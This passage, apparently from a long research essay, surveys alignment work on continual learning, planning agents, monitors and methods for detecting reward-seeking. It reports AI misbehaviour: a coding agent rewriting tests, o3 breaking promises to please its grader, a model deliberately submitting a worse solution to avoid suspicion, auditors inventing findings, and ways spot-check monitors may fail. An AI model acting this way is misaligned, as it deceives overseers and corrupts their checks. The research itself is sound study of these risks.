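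Jackson and colleagues argue that such cheating is harder to get away with when real users supply the feedback than in a simulation, where a cheating model gets a higher score. Their argument seems right for faults that annoy users, but it is less convincing for flattery, which users may reward, or for harm to people who never use the product.

### Why spot checks might fail

Some plans for supervising advanced AI have a weaker but trusted system check a small sample of a stronger system's decisions. Byrnes considers a checker that examines 0.1% of them. Suppose the stronger system has spent six months working out a strategy for a new company, and the checker has to judge its decision to drop a supplier. The decision depends on what the stronger system has learned about the market, staff and product. The checker would need to learn most of that too, so judging one decision could take nearly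 as much work as judging all of them. Byrnes adds that learning the same new ideas might change the checker and make it less trustworthy.

The argument is strongest for decisions about strategy, but some faults are visible without any background knowledge. To detect leaks, Al-Tawaha and colleagues put unique passwords in the agents' files and then searched for those passwords in the agents' replies, files and logs, which required no understanding of the project.

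They also built a monitor that examined each request and the memories the agent had retrieved for it, before the agent replied. It caught 97% to 98% of the failures, though its other scores imply that roughly half of its warnings were false alarms. The monitor is still a useful reply to Byrnes, because a reviewer can inspect what an agent has retrieved even after months of work. But this works only if the agent stores what it learns as notes, because learning stored in the weights would leave no list of retrieved memories to examine.

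### Protecting safety while a model learns

Much of the evidence for decay comes from training in which nobody tried to preserve safety, so it may overstate the danger for a careful developer. *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* filtered out the examples with the largest gradients and preserved alignment much better, with little loss of performance on the tasks the models were learning. Restoring safety after it has decayed looks harder. When Shao and colleagues gave one self-trained model additional safety training, its rate of safe answers rose only from 59.5% to 62.75%, still below its rate before self-training.

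Developers may also want some safety behaviour to change. *Beyond Static Models* (2026), a survey, notes that laws, social norms and known failures change, and proposes training that balances new preferences against old ones. Leaving out an optional term for stored examples, the quantity to minimize is

*L* = *L*ₙₑw + λ*R*,

where *L*ₙₑw measures how badly the model meets current preferences and *R* measures how far it has moved from earlier approved behaviour. A large λ keeps the model stable but makes mistakes hard to correct, and a small λ allows drift. The formula makes the trade-off explicit without showing which value is safe.

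Other researchers want guarantees about updates. *Provably Safe Model Updates* (2025) seeks formal limits on what an update can do, including safety guarantees based on a finite number of examples. *In-Cell Learning* proposes a way to keep learning without changing the released file, and proves that training cannot take the model outside a defined set of weights. Such proofs could replace many repeated tests, but only for properties that have been defined, and "doesn't manipulate people" is much harder to define than "doesn't reveal this password".

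*Angles of attack for continual learning safety*, a June 2026 post, is more optimistic about training the assistant's character so thoroughly that even direct retraining can't easily override it. That would restore some of the last-mover advantage, since later learning would have less effect on what the assistant had already learned.

In *LLM AGI will have memory, and memory changes alignment*, Herd worries about a kind of change that none of these methods clearly covers. An agent that values being helpful and harmless to people might conclude that some animals or AIs count as people, and then apply the same stated values very differently. In *The case for countermeasures to memetic spread of misaligned values*, Redwood Research considers a worse possibility, in which an AI that starts out aligned becomes a consistent schemer through its long-term memories, though it expects some countermeasures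 to require fairly few resources.

Herd has since become more hopeful and thinks developers can probably align agents built on language models until they are about as capable and independent as a person. The plan is to make following instructions the agent's central goal, use several safeguards together and rely little or not at all on reinforcement learning for alignment. People could then tell the agent to help them find and correct changes in its goals. Herd also sees it as an advantage that these agents think in English, because developers can check the agents' reasoning as they learn.

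Both advantages depend on properties that may not last. GPT-6 Astra's chain of thought reveals less than its predecessor's did, and an agent that had become less willing to follow instructions would be poor at helping to restore that willingness. Herd doesn't claim that the plan is safe, expects matters to get "really dicey" beyond human level, and puts humanity's chance of long-term survival at around 50%. But researchers can test the early part of the plan now. In 2025, Herd suggested giving simple agents memory in text-based virtual worlds and watching how their beliefs and values change. The agents would not need to be competent at anything else.

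## Agents that plan with a world model and learn from reward

Herd's hopes rest on agents built from language models. Byrnes's brain-like AGI would instead plan with a world model and learn its goals from reward. LeCun wants to build the planning part of such an agent without most of the reward learning, and thinks the result would be safer than a chatbot.

### How a planning agent chooses

The agent starts from its estimate of the present situation and generates some candidate plans. For each plan, the world model predicts the situation after every step, and the agent adds up the reward it expects along the way. It can't look ahead forever, so at the end of the plan it adds an estimate, learned from experience, of the reward still to come. A plan with *n* steps gets the score

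*r*₁ + γ*r*₂ + … + γⁿ⁻¹*r*ₙ + γⁿ*V*(*s*ₙ),

where the *r*s are the predicted rewards, *s*ₙ is the predicted situation at the end, *V* is the learned estimate of later reward, and γ is a number slightly below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. The agent takes the first step of the best plan, sees what happens, corrects its world model and its value estimate, and plans again.

Dreamer, a line of agents that began at Google, trains inside its world model beforehand and then acts on what it learned there, without searching for a plan as it acts. *TRAP* (2026) points out that comparisons between predicted futures still determine what both DreamerV3 and the planner TD-MPC2 do.

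Suppose a coding agent has a program that fails ten tests, and the agent earns one point for each test that starts to pass. It compares a pair of two-step plans, using γ = 0.9.

| Plan | Step 1 | Step 2 | Later value | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read the program, then repair it | 0 | 7 | 3 | 0 + 6.3 + 2.43 = 8.73 |
| Rewrite the tests so that they always pass | 10 | 0 | 0 | 10 |

The agent rewrites the tests. Its world model may correctly predict that the program will still be broken and the user annoyed, but neither prediction affects the plan's score. The developer could subtract five points for editing the test file, which would cut that plan's score to 5 and make the agent repair the program. But a plan that instead alters the software that runs the tests would still score 10.

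Learning then strengthens the preference. If the agent had expected 6 points from this position and got 10, a typical update would raise its estimate part of the way, say to 8. Continual reward can correct an agent that is mistaken about what earns reward, but this agent was already right about what earns reward.

### Three expectations formed on chatbots

Researchers who work with chatbots expect a model that understands an instruction to follow it in its ordinary sense. In a January 2026 post, *New version of “Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety”*, Byrnes gives the example of asking Claude Code to make sure that a file has no memory leaks. The model could satisfy the request by deleting all the code in the file, but it seldom would. A chatbot learns both to understand requests and to follow them from human writing, which shows people making requests and responding to them. In the planning agent,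 the world model holds the understanding, but the score determines what the agent does. Byrnes illustrates this with MuZero, a 2019 DeepMind program that learned board games and Atari games by planning with a learned model. If its reward were always zero, it would act at random forever.

Researchers also tend to think of reward training as a mild adjustment to existing behaviour. This fits RLHF well, because developers usually subtract a penalty from the reward when a model drifts from its earlier behaviour. In the ideal case, training multiplies the probability of each answer by *e*^(*R*/β), where *R* is the answer's reward and β is the strength of the penalty, then rescales the probabilities so they sum to one. Suppose a model gives a certain answer 1% of the time, and that answer earns 3 points more than each of the others. With β = 1, training raises its share to about 17%. With β = 0.25,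 the share becomes 99.9%. An answer that had zero probability before training stays at zero, whatever its reward.

A planner that learns from scratch has no earlier behaviour to stay close to, so it takes whichever plan scores best, even if no person has ever tried anything like it. Byrnes calls RLHF "a gentle thumb on the scale" and says that reward in a brain-like AGI has to build the whole range of behaviour. Even for language models, that description of RLHF is becoming less accurate. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes reward hacking as a recurring result of optimizing capable models against imperfect measures, and says the risks grow with capability.

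The remaining expectation is that too much optimization produces nonsense, an extreme form of the decline in answer quality that Gao and colleagues measured. In *Foom & Doom 2*, Byrnes argues that this would not hold for a brain-like AGI. He answers an imagined objection that a model printing "bean bean bean" has become less capable and is therefore harmless. He replies that chatbots break down this way because their abilities come from pretraining, and strong reward training damages those abilities. A brain-like AGI would get its abilities from reward learning, so without a penalty for departing from its starting behaviour, it would get better at whatever its reward function specifies. A penalty strong enough to keep it close to that behaviour would also keep it useless.

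The reply is persuasive about where the abilities come from. But the clearest cases of programs learning great skill from scratch through reward are in games, where winning is easy to define and the program can practise millions of times. Nobody has yet seen what equally strong optimization would do in an open world.

### Byrnes's forecast

*Foom & Doom 1* (2025), also by Byrnes, argues that such an agent is coming. The human cortex is roughly uniform, and Byrnes thinks it learns nearly everything from scratch. A fairly small genome specifies the brain, and people invented farming, science and computers without any change to the brain's design. Byrnes concludes that a compact and very general learning algorithm must exist, and thinks language models use a different, weaker kind. An AI that used the brain's algorithm would plan and learn from reward, so MuZero is a better guide to its safety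 than a chatbot.

Byrnes argues that so powerful a method could exist without anyone having found it yet, because people sometimes miss simple ideas for a long time, such as wheels on suitcases. In 2025 Byrnes also pointed to the Riemann hypothesis, which was still unproven despite a million-dollar prize. AI helped to prove it in November 2026, which suggests that AI could also shorten the search for a new learning algorithm, though it doesn't refute Byrnes's argument. Byrnes had considered that possibility, and worries more about what happens after the discovery than about who makes it.

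Byrnes guesses that superintelligent brain-like AGI is 5 to 25 years away, that getting there from the first impressive results will take at most 30 person-years of work, and that a single gaming graphics card could run and even train a human-level system. The brain is good evidence that an algorithm for such a system exists, but much weaker evidence that engineers will find it soon or that it will run on cheap hardware.

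Failures in which agents follow a reward function too literally would return, because somebody has to write that function. Byrnes divides the brain into a learning subsystem, which includes the cortex, and a steering subsystem in the hypothalamus and brainstem, which supplies the rewards, as an essay in Asterisk explains. The steering subsystem evolved in people, but developers of a brain-like AGI would have to write one themselves, and Byrnes says nobody knows what to put in it. Byrnes also sees no principled line between a clever solution and a loophole, so a search that finds one will also find the other.

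Instead of writing rules, a developer might train a classifier on human judgements of good and bad behaviour, as in RLHF, and use it as the reward function. Byrnes doubts that this would work, and expects a capable agent to learn to avoid getting caught rather than to behave well. Byrnes proposes a reward that also depends on what the agent is thinking, and is somewhat hopeful about it because human compassion seems to come from such a system. Byrnes guesses that the relevant part of our innate drives would take dozens to hundreds of lines of code.

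According to a sympathetic essay in Asterisk, Byrnes has not fully worked out the hypotheses behind this hope in either biological or computational terms, and testing them might take very large brain-mapping projects. The forecast also assumes that developers will stop training by imitation. In *The End of Robot Learning and The Last Research Agenda*, however, Kyle Vedder predicts that robots will be trained much as language models are, with large-scale pretraining by imitation followed by reinforcement learning, which for robots would happen in simulation. If he is right, reinforcement learning would again start from behaviour that people had demonstrated, although demonstrations of folding laundry probably carry less information about human values than a large collection of text does.

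### LeCun's objectives and guardrails

LeCun agrees with Byrnes that planning with a world model will lead to human-level AI and that language models will not, but he draws the opposite conclusion about safety. In slides for a Harvard talk, LeCun (2024) calls for systems that are safe "by design, not by fine-tuning". One reason, which LeCun gives in *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026), is that developers can fine-tune a language model on common questions, but there will always be a long tail of others on which it may produce nonsense. A model that relies on fine-tuning for safety may likewise behave unsafely in situations its fine-tuning did not cover.

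LeCun's design, called objective-driven AI, gives the agent a target and limits on how to reach it. In simplified form, the agent looks for the actions that minimize

*D*(*ŝ*ₙ, *g*), subject to *c*(*ŝ*ₜ) ≤ 0 at every step *t*.

Here *ŝ*ₜ is the predicted situation after step *t*, and *D* measures how far the final prediction is from the goal *g*. The guardrail *c* might be the predicted force on any person minus 20 newtons. The agent would then reject every plan in which it expects to push someone with more than 20 newtons of force, even if the plan would reach the goal faster.

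This guardrail has an advantage over a trained refusal because it applies to every plan the agent considers, and a user can't argue it away or get around it by rewording the request. It also doesn't share the weakness that refusals in language models have shown on requests unlike those covered in safety training. dig.watch's *Steering the future of AI* reports that LeCun compares the result to aircraft, which careful engineering and regulation have made safe.

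Force on a person is fairly easy to measure, but deception isn't, so a developer who had to write "don't deceive the customer" as a function would face the same problem as Byrnes's reward programmer. Small mistakes in writing the guardrails also matter because the agent, unlike an aircraft, searches for the best permitted plan and will tend to end up at the edge of what the guardrails permit. The proposal is also incomplete. *VJEPA* (2026) describes LeCun's hierarchical version as a blueprint without a training objective or learning algorithm.

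LeCun has become more insistent since the summer's incidents. In *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction* (Forlini, 2026), LeCun called the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents "totally preventable" and blamed badly designed sandboxes, saying, "Those agents are doing exactly what they've been asked to do." In Seoul on 12 October, LeCun again said that better architecture and safety engineering could control such risks, according to the Chinese financial site 金融界 (*图灵奖得主杨立昆：AI下一阶段突破将来自世界模型*, 2026). But Byrnes fears an agent that does exactly what its objective specifies. Byrnes and LeCun disagree about whether engineers can write an objective, and enough limits, to make such an agent safe.

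### What world-model agents can do

Existing agents are far from either vision. *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (2025) reports that Dreamer 4 learned to obtain diamonds in Minecraft from recorded play alone, by practising inside its world model. That model has a short memory and often predicts the player's inventory wrongly. It is also a transformer, so someone who expected danger only after transformers were replaced would have grouped Dreamer 4 with chatbots, although it learns and chooses actions very differently. Danijar Hafner, one of Dreamer's creators, has since co-founded Embo, which raised $110 million in November 2026 to build world models for humanoid robots (Faisal, 2026, *Ex-DeepMind Duo's Robot-Brain Startup Embo Raises $110 Million Seed*).

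V-JEPA 2, from Meta, is closest to LeCun's design. It learned from over a million hours of internet video, and a version called V-JEPA 2-AC then learned the effects of actions from a small amount of robot data. To move a robot arm, developers give V-JEPA 2-AC an image of the goal. The system scores sequences of actions by how close their predicted results come to that image, carries out the first action of the best sequence, and plans again. It has the objective in LeCun's formula but not the guardrails, and it doesn't need a reward. *RoboJEPA* (2026) explains this method and extends the work to larger models and several kinds of robot.

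Google DeepMind's Genie, the other well-known line of work, generates worlds for agents or people to act in. *Genie 4* (Hadsell, Rivas and Qi, 2026) introduced a version that runs in real time with sound. Genie is a simulator and doesn't choose actions towards a goal, so it provides little evidence by itself about how a planning agent would behave.

None of these systems could plausibly deceive or resist its developers, so Byrnes's main prediction remains untested. Safety tests have covered the more basic problem of what happens when a planner relies on a faulty prediction.

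### When more planning makes a worse plan

*A Plan or an Adversarial Example?* (Tian, Wen and Li, 2026) tested planners on three published world models. A standard planner tries 300 sequences of actions, keeps the 30 with the best predicted results, and draws the next 300 from a distribution fitted to those 30. It does this for 30 rounds. Tian and colleagues ran the current plan in a simulator after every round to see whether more rounds helped.

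On a task that involves getting through a door between two rooms, 56% of plans succeeded after 11 rounds of search, 39% after 30 and 28% after 60, even though the world model predicted better and better results. A plan can look good because it is good or because the model overestimates it, and a longer search finds more overestimated plans. The final plan failed on 64 (52%) of the 122 problems that some round had solved. This failure rate was between 14% and 68% in 7 of the 13 combinations of model, task and planner, and at most 8% in the other 6.

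On this task, the model's predicted cost was no useful guide to which plans would fail, separating failing plans from successful ones at 0.51, where 0.5 is guessing. Tian and colleagues then added a small network that infers which actions would have produced the predicted situations. When the planner avoided plans whose actions didn't match the inferred ones, success rose from 39% to 76%, with at most 3.1% more planning time. Wrong position labels in the published training data caused part of the trouble on this task, so the drop from 56% to 39% may exaggerate the problem for carefully built models. Similar failures occurred elsewhere, though, and frequent replanning reduces but does not eliminate them.

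These results partly support the expectation that too much optimization yields nonsense, since the planner became worse at its task. But it became worse because it exploited errors in its world model, and a plan based on such errors fails to reach the goal. An agent that kept learning would have a reason to correct them. An agent that exploits an error in its reward function, as the coding agent did, still gets the reward, so it has no reason to correct the error. Better world models would therefore make exploiting model errors rarer and could make exploiting reward errors more effective. A researcher who had studied only today's planners might form the same reassuring belief about optimization that experience with chatbots encourages.

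A failed plan can also cause harm. *Towards Safe World Models* (2026), a survey, describes a system that loses track of an obstacle, predicts a clear path and chooses it, with too little time left to stop. A guardrail that checks predictions would let that plan through. *JEPA-Shield* (2026) adds a separate component that learns to recognise unsafe situations, because its world model is trained without direct information about safety.

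*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) examines how far such errors can be avoided. It compares policies, which are rules for choosing actions. Let *J*(π) be the reward that policy π really earns on average and *J*′(π) the reward that the world model predicts. The model is exploitable if there are two policies for which

*J*(π₁) > *J*(π₂) but *J*′(π₂) > *J*′(π₁).

For example, a delivery robot might actually earn 8 points by going around a crowd and 2 by going through it, while its model correctly predicts 8 for going around but predicts 10 for going through. The paper proves that, with trivial exceptions, any world model that ranks policies differently from reality is exploitable in this sense if the agent can choose from a large enough set of policies. Restricting the agent to a short list of policies doesn't guarantee safety, although in the corresponding theory of reward hacking,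 an imperfect reward can be safe under that restriction.

The theorem shows that a bad reversal exists somewhere, but not that a planner will find it or that it will do much harm. The paper also derives a "safe horizon", within which reversals above a chosen size can't occur. Errors build up as the model predicts further ahead, so the horizon may be short. If each predicted step has an independent 2% chance of going seriously wrong, a 50-step prediction has about a 36% chance (0.98⁵⁰) of containing no serious error. LeCun's guardrails would therefore be more trustworthy for the next few movements of a robot arm than for a plan that takes months.

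### Language models inside planning agents

Developers may combine language models with planners rather than choose between them. In a comment on *Foom & Doom 2*, Ryan Greenblatt predicted that if something like MuZero became important, developers would probably use language models as components of it. Genie 4 already combines the two, with Gemini models planning in the background to keep its simulated world consistent, according to gen-ai.news' *Google Deepmind's Genie 4 puts a modern spin on agent designs* (2026).

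How much of the old intuition survives in a hybrid would depend on the language model's job.

| The language model's job | What researchers could still expect | What they could not |
|---|---|---|
| Propose plans for the planner to compare | plans like those a chatbot suggests | that the planner will prefer the typical ones |
| Turn an instruction into a goal | a goal that fits the instruction's ordinary sense | that the planner will reach it by ordinary means |
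| Judge the predicted results | sensible judgements of familiar results | sensible judgements of results found by heavy search |

Having the language model generate the plans keeps optimization mild. If it generates ten plans and the planner picks the best, a plan the model would generate once in 1,000 tries has at most about a 1 in 100 chance of being chosen. By contrast, the planner Tian and colleagues tested compared 9,000 sequences of actions for each problem, none of which had to resemble anything a person would do.

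A language model that judges plans could help with guardrails that are hard to write, such as a rule against deceiving customers, because it has a fair grasp of what deception means. But the planner would then search for whatever the judge rates highly, including results it rates highly by mistake. A language model's good judgement in conversation may also not carry over to the agent's actions. In tests by Sun and colleagues, language models refused far fewer dangerous tasks when they controlled a robot directly than when they responded in text.

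The judge also needs predictions it can interpret. A language model with vision can inspect the scenes generated by a world model that predicts images, but V-JEPA's predictions are lists of numbers with no obvious translation. Planning with those numbers is much faster, however. *From Generation to Simulation* (2026) puts V-JEPA 2-AC's planning time at about 16 seconds per action, compared with about four minutes for a planner that generates images. A company that wanted a language model to check every plan might therefore have to accept planning that is about fifteen times slower, or find a way to translate the numbers.

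## Habits of mind that do not depend on the architecture

Nobody knows whether the next systems will plan in pictures, in numbers that no one can translate, or with a language model inside, so researchers can't prepare for one design and ignore the rest. In 2022 the alignment researcher John Wentworth advised working within the current framework, but looking there for principles simple and general enough to still apply after it is replaced.

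Wentworth's example is a theorem that Emmy Noether published in 1918, which shows that every symmetry in the laws of physics comes with a quantity that stays constant. For example, the laws are the same here as they are a metre to the left, which implies that momentum is conserved. Noether's proof covered only classical physics, but the principle carried over to quantum mechanics. Wentworth thinks such principles also helped physicists find the new theory, because they ruled out most of the alternatives. He therefore doesn't try to guess the next paradigm directly, because knowing where the current one fails leaves far too many possible replacements.

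It is hard to tell beforehand which principles will last. Wentworth mostly advises asking oneself whether an idea will last, trusting the answer, and favouring ideas that are simple and already work on more than one kind of system. His own example shows that people can disagree about what survived a change even after it has happened. He wrote that Chris Olah's team had done good work on image networks and then had to restart from roughly nothing when transformers arrived. A reader replied that one of the team's main ideas, that networks contain small circuits with recognisable functions and that different networks learn similar ones, had carried over rather well.

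A principle can also look general because everyone has studied similar systems. Superposition, the idea that networks pack unrelated concepts into the same neurons, is simple, and many researchers adopted it. *David Africa's Shortform* (Africa, 2026) summarizes an essay by Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire, who helped popularize the idea and now argues that networks mostly don't do this. In his audit of the language model Qwen3-32B, about 90% of neurons seemed to have one main job, and only 2–4% looked like arbitrary mixtures. He attributes some of the earlier evidence to weak tools and older architectures. This is still a working hypothesis, but if he is right, an idea that would have passed Wentworth's test partly described the networks of the time.

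Habits of mind are more likely than theories like this one to survive a change of architecture, because they assume less about the AI. Six are common in alignment research, and each makes only a few assumptions.

### Ask what the training rewards

Researchers with this habit ask which behaviour would score best in training, regardless of what the developer intended, and what else would become more common along with it. These questions apply wherever some process makes high-scoring behaviour more frequent. Such a process shaped the agent that drove its boat in circles, and one would also shape the planning agents that Byrnes expects.

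The underlying mathematics is older than AI. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, derived a formula for how a trait spreads during training and found that it was the Price equation, which George Price published in 1970 to describe natural selection:

Δ*T* = Cov(ω, *s*) + E[ωΔ*s*]

*T* is the average level of the trait, *s* is how strongly a given output shows it, and ω is the factor by which a training step multiplies that output's probability. The last term covers outputs whose score changes. It is zero for any trait that people can judge from the output alone, since a flattering answer is equally flattering whichever version of the model wrote it. Suppose half of a model's answers are flattering, and a training step multiplies their probability by 1.2 and that of the other answers by 0.8. The covariance is 0.5 × 1.2 − 0.5 = 0.1, so flattery rises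 from 50% to 60%. This can happen even if the reward has nothing to do with flattery, for example because the flattering answers were also more often correct.

Soubki and colleagues first checked this on a simple table of 512 prompts with 16 possible actions each, without a language model. They rewarded a hidden quality and tracked a trait that the reward ignored. The trait became more common when it was positively correlated with quality and less common when the correlation was negative. The equation also closely matched how far wrong hints swayed a small language model rewarded only for correct arithmetic.

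Developers can use the same reasoning before training starts. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes the push that a batch of training gives a behaviour as proportional to how often the model already does it, multiplied by its advantage, which is how much better than average it scores. A behaviour that appears in 1% of answers with an advantage of 0.5 gets a push of 0.005, while a behaviour that appears in 20% of answers with an advantage of 0.1 gets 0.02, four times as much. Beam's developers used such predictions to adjust the reward, and suppressed habits such as needless formatting.

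The habit changed a more serious conclusion in July 2026. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) tested whether training on reward had taught OpenAI's o3 to do what its developers intended or whatever its grader, the automated process that scores its work, would reward. These two aims produce the same behaviour as long as the grader rewards what the developers want. So the researchers took an early and a late version from a training run without safety training, made two copies of each, and trained one on each of two sets of invented documents. In one set, the grader rewarded finishing the task and OpenAI's leadership preferred honesty, while in the other the grader rewarded honesty and the leadership preferred finishing the task. Each copy then faced a coding task that it could complete only by breaking a promise to its supervisor.

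| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when documents said the grader rewards finishing | Broke the promise when documents said the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The late version that had read about a grader that favored honesty kept its word 91% of the time, and someone who tested only that version might well have called it honest. The other copy shows that much of this honesty depended on what the model expected to score well.

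Apollo Research, which ran this study with OpenAI, had already changed its priorities. It said in its *Apollo Update May 2026* that tests of current models can't show what the next generation will do, and that it would concentrate on how training produces scheming. On 3 December it published *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues from Apollo, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research. The paper introduces Trait Selection Decomposition, a mathematical framework that splits the change in a trait's frequency into the training pressures that cause it, so that researchers can quantify arguments they had previously made only in words. One of its predictions is that, for a fixed amount of computing, more varied training favours strategies that work everywhere, such as seeking reward.

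An earlier toy model, from *Physics of RL*, helps explain the prediction. Suppose a developer can run 10,000 practice attempts. If they are all on one task, the model has many chances to learn tricks specific to that task. If they are spread over 1,000 tasks, it gets only ten attempts at each, but all 10,000 can still teach it to work out what a grader will reward, provided that this skill transfers between tasks. The toy model relies on assumptions that *Physics of RL* calls unrealistic, including that getting better at a task in the ordinary way never helps a model that is thinking about reward.

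Several assumptions in this work are specific to language models. Højmark's method needs a system that forms beliefs by reading documents and has some notion of a grader. An agent trained on camera recordings might meet neither condition. The framework of van der Weij and colleagues seems to assume less, since any system trained by reward has traits that become more or less frequent, but its prediction about reward-seeking matters only if the system can think about its reward. Language models have read a great deal about how AI is trained. According to *toy models of initialisation effects on rl dynamics*, a post from the research group Geodesic, later reward training depends heavily on the starting point set by pretraining and early fine-tuning, and common behaviours tend to become more common. An agent that learned from scratch would have a very different starting point.

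The Price equation applies only if every output the system can produce after a training step was already possible before it. A language model meets this condition because it gives every text some probability, however small. A planner that always takes its highest-scoring plan gives all other plans a probability of zero, so a slight change in its estimates can make it do something it has never done before. Researchers studying such an agent would have to ask which of the plans it might consider the reward could favour, since a record of its past behaviour would help little.

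It could also become hard to say what the training signal is. *Alignment by Socialization* (2026) points out that what an agent has learned stays stable only if later environments don't push against it, and that repeated reward for finishing tasks could undo what people had taught it. *Optimisation over non-stationary distributions creates weirder minds* describes several possible results when objectives keep changing, including a system that switches strategies depending on which situation it thinks it is in. Factors other than reward also affect which AIs are selected. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* argues that the reasons for expecting AIs to seek reward apply to other goals that would get them selected, such as being the version that the developer decides to release.

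### Compare the result with a control

A control repeats a measurement in a case where the proposed explanation can't be right. Running one requires that researchers can repeat the measurement and vary something between repetitions, which is close to the minimum for any experiment.

*Self-reward can elicit diverse model personas* (Ziqian Zhong, October 2026) reports 60 training runs in which a small language model scored each of its own answers from 0 to 9 and then trained on those scores. Before this training, the model always denied having feelings. Afterward, many versions claimed to have them, and a few said they were suffering. The result is less striking because many of the trained models also said yes to almost any other question, so Zhong also counted the claims after excluding models that said yes too readily.

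Højmark and colleagues had a similar problem, because o3 might simply have become more responsive to anything it had read in training documents, whether or not it concerned graders. So they also invented documents about disagreements that didn't involve a grader. On coding tasks, the model's response to those documents changed little over the training run, while its tendency to side with graders grew.

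The simplest baseline is often whatever people used before the new method. Researchers built sparse autoencoders to find concepts that neurons supposedly jumble together. Cammarata compared the autoencoders with the neurons themselves, and by Africa's account, the autoencoders had mostly found copies of existing neurons. Researchers could make the same comparison for any network with neurons, transformer or not. But a control would fail on a new system if it ruled out the wrong explanation, and people who had not yet seen that system go wrong might not notice.

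### Change the suspected cause

The long-tailed widowbird is an African bird whose males grow tail feathers about half a metre long. Males with long tails might do well because females like the tails, or because strong males happen to have long ones. As Soubki and colleagues recount, Malte Andersson settled part of the question in 1982 by shortening some males' tails and gluing feathers onto others. Males with lengthened tails mated more successfully, but those with shortened tails held their territories just as long, so the tail affected what females did, with no sign that it affected fights over land.

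Andersson had no theory of how a widowbird's brain works and didn't need one. The experimental habit should survive a change of architecture for the same reason. It requires only that researchers can change one thing, leave the rest more or less alone and observe the result.

Højmark and colleagues changed o3's beliefs because reading its reasoning had left too much unclear. On tests aimed at reward-seeking, the two versions of o3 mentioned the grader in 30–32% of transcripts but acted to please it in 39–42%. Even when the model mentioned the grader, its reasoning often didn't lead clearly to its final action. Counting mentions would have given only a loose correlation, whereas giving two copies of the model opposite beliefs showed that the beliefs affected its behavior.

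But an intervention may change more than researchers intend. In the early version of o3, both sets of documents greatly lowered the rate of broken promises. Højmark and colleagues suspect that documents about honesty made honesty more salient to the model, regardless of what they said about the grader. Comparing the two sets was still informative because both presumably had this side effect. With only one set, the researchers might have concluded that the model was following its grader's preferences when the change came merely from exposure to many documents about promises.

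Changing a chatbot's beliefs by training it on documents is now a familiar procedure with known faults. On a new system, nobody would know the typical side effects of such a change. To change what a sensor-trained robot expects to earn reward, for example, developers might have to change the reward and retrain the robot, which would also change it in many other respects.

### Suspect the test

Checking whether a system behaves the same in ordinary use as in tests makes sense even if the system isn't cunning. Its behaviour depends on its inputs, and the inputs in a test usually differ from those in ordinary use. "AI Safety Gridworlds" (2017) tested for this difference in agents that weren't cunning, using an environment where the supervisor was sometimes absent.

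The problem is worse with more capable systems. Højmark and colleagues trained a belief about the grader's preferences into each model's weights, although stating the preferences in the prompt would have been much easier. Their examples show the problem with prompting. One model sided with the users, and its stated reason was that graders would reward this. Another treated the stated grader preference as a trap and followed OpenAI's leadership instead. The scores would have counted both models as loyal to people, which was nearly the opposite of the truth for the first. Training made the test harder to recognise, though perhaps not impossible.

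Researchers who work with chatbots know many of the signs that can reveal a test, such as a story that is too tidy or a file that conveniently explains the grading, but they know few such signs for other systems. A robot might behave differently in a laboratory because of the lighting or the absence of children, and the record of its behaviour would contain no remark about this. An agent that learns continually might learn from the tests themselves how they differ from ordinary use.

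The habit can also do harm if a researcher explains away every good result by saying that the system knew it was in a test, because then no evidence of good behaviour would ever be enough. The suspicion is useful when it leads to a prediction, for example that the behaviour will get worse if the test looks more like ordinary work.

### Plant a fault and look for it

If a method finds no deception in a model, either the model isn't deceptive or the method doesn't work. Researchers can make the second possibility less likely by building a system with a known fault, called a model organism, and checking whether the method finds it. Højmark and colleagues tried their method on a version of gpt-oss-120b that others had trained to cheat on tests. The documents used in the method shifted this model's behaviour towards the grader's preferences by 86 percentage points on average, compared with 33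 for the ordinary model.

In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (December 2026) tried to repeat the study on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after its reward training, and didn't find the effect. Olmo may not seek reward, or it may learn less from invented documents than o3 does, in which case the method would find little whatever Olmo's motives were. Another planted fault would help to distinguish these explanations, by testing the method on a copy of Olmo deliberately trained to seek reward.

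Rosu and Wang (2026), in *Training Alignment Auditors via Reinforcement Learning*, trained a language model to investigate other models. They hid bad behaviours in the targets' instructions so that they could check the auditor's conclusions. With simple rewards, the auditor learned to manufacture alarming findings or to announce conclusions it hadn't established. It did better when a judge compared two investigations of the same target, but Rosu and Wang also had to include targets without planted faults to keep false alarms rare. When half of the training used these targets, the small auditor scored 72.7 for audit quality, against 68.0 for the much larger Claude Opus 4.6, and 99.6 for avoiding false alarms.

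The habit assumes that developers can put a fault into the system on purpose, and that finding it resembles finding a natural one. Developers should be able to plant faults in anything that people train, but the resemblance is already doubtful for chatbots. Rosu and Wang cite a test called AuditBench, in which the auditing systems that companies use largely failed on models that had been hardened against them. Their own auditor did carry over from faults hidden in instructions to faults trained into the weights, which is encouraging. If an agent doesn't read instructions, developers would have to train the faults in, which is harder, and a small version of the agent might be too simple to have the faults that matter.

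### Read what the system did

A score leaves out most of what a model did. Højmark and colleagues mention a case from Anthropic's report on Claude Mythos in which a model got hold of the correct answers without permission, then deliberately submitted a worse solution because a perfect one "would look suspicious if anyone checks". Its score would have looked unremarkable, but anyone who read the transcript would have reached a very different conclusion about the model.

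In Zhong's experiment, some of the runs in which a model trained on its own scores ended in strings of hyphenated nonsense, and one model's output included claims that its answer was complete, well structured and worth a "full Band 10/10".

All this assumes that the system leaves a record and that somebody can recognise what is odd in it. A robot leaves recordings, and an agent that operates a computer leaves logs. The more immediate difficulty is that there is too much to read. Rosu and Wang had 81,000 transcripts to go through to find out what their auditor had learned. They had a model summarize each one in a paragraph, then sorted the paragraphs into 14 named types of strategy. That is a sensible way to decide what to read, but a researcher who stops there has gone back to reading summaries, written by a language model with blind spots of its own.

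The record could also be uninformative for a new kind of system, because it would not show the plans the system rejected. People experienced at reading transcripts would, for example, watch a robot arm move a cup and have little idea which movements were normal for that robot.

### A habit needs skills

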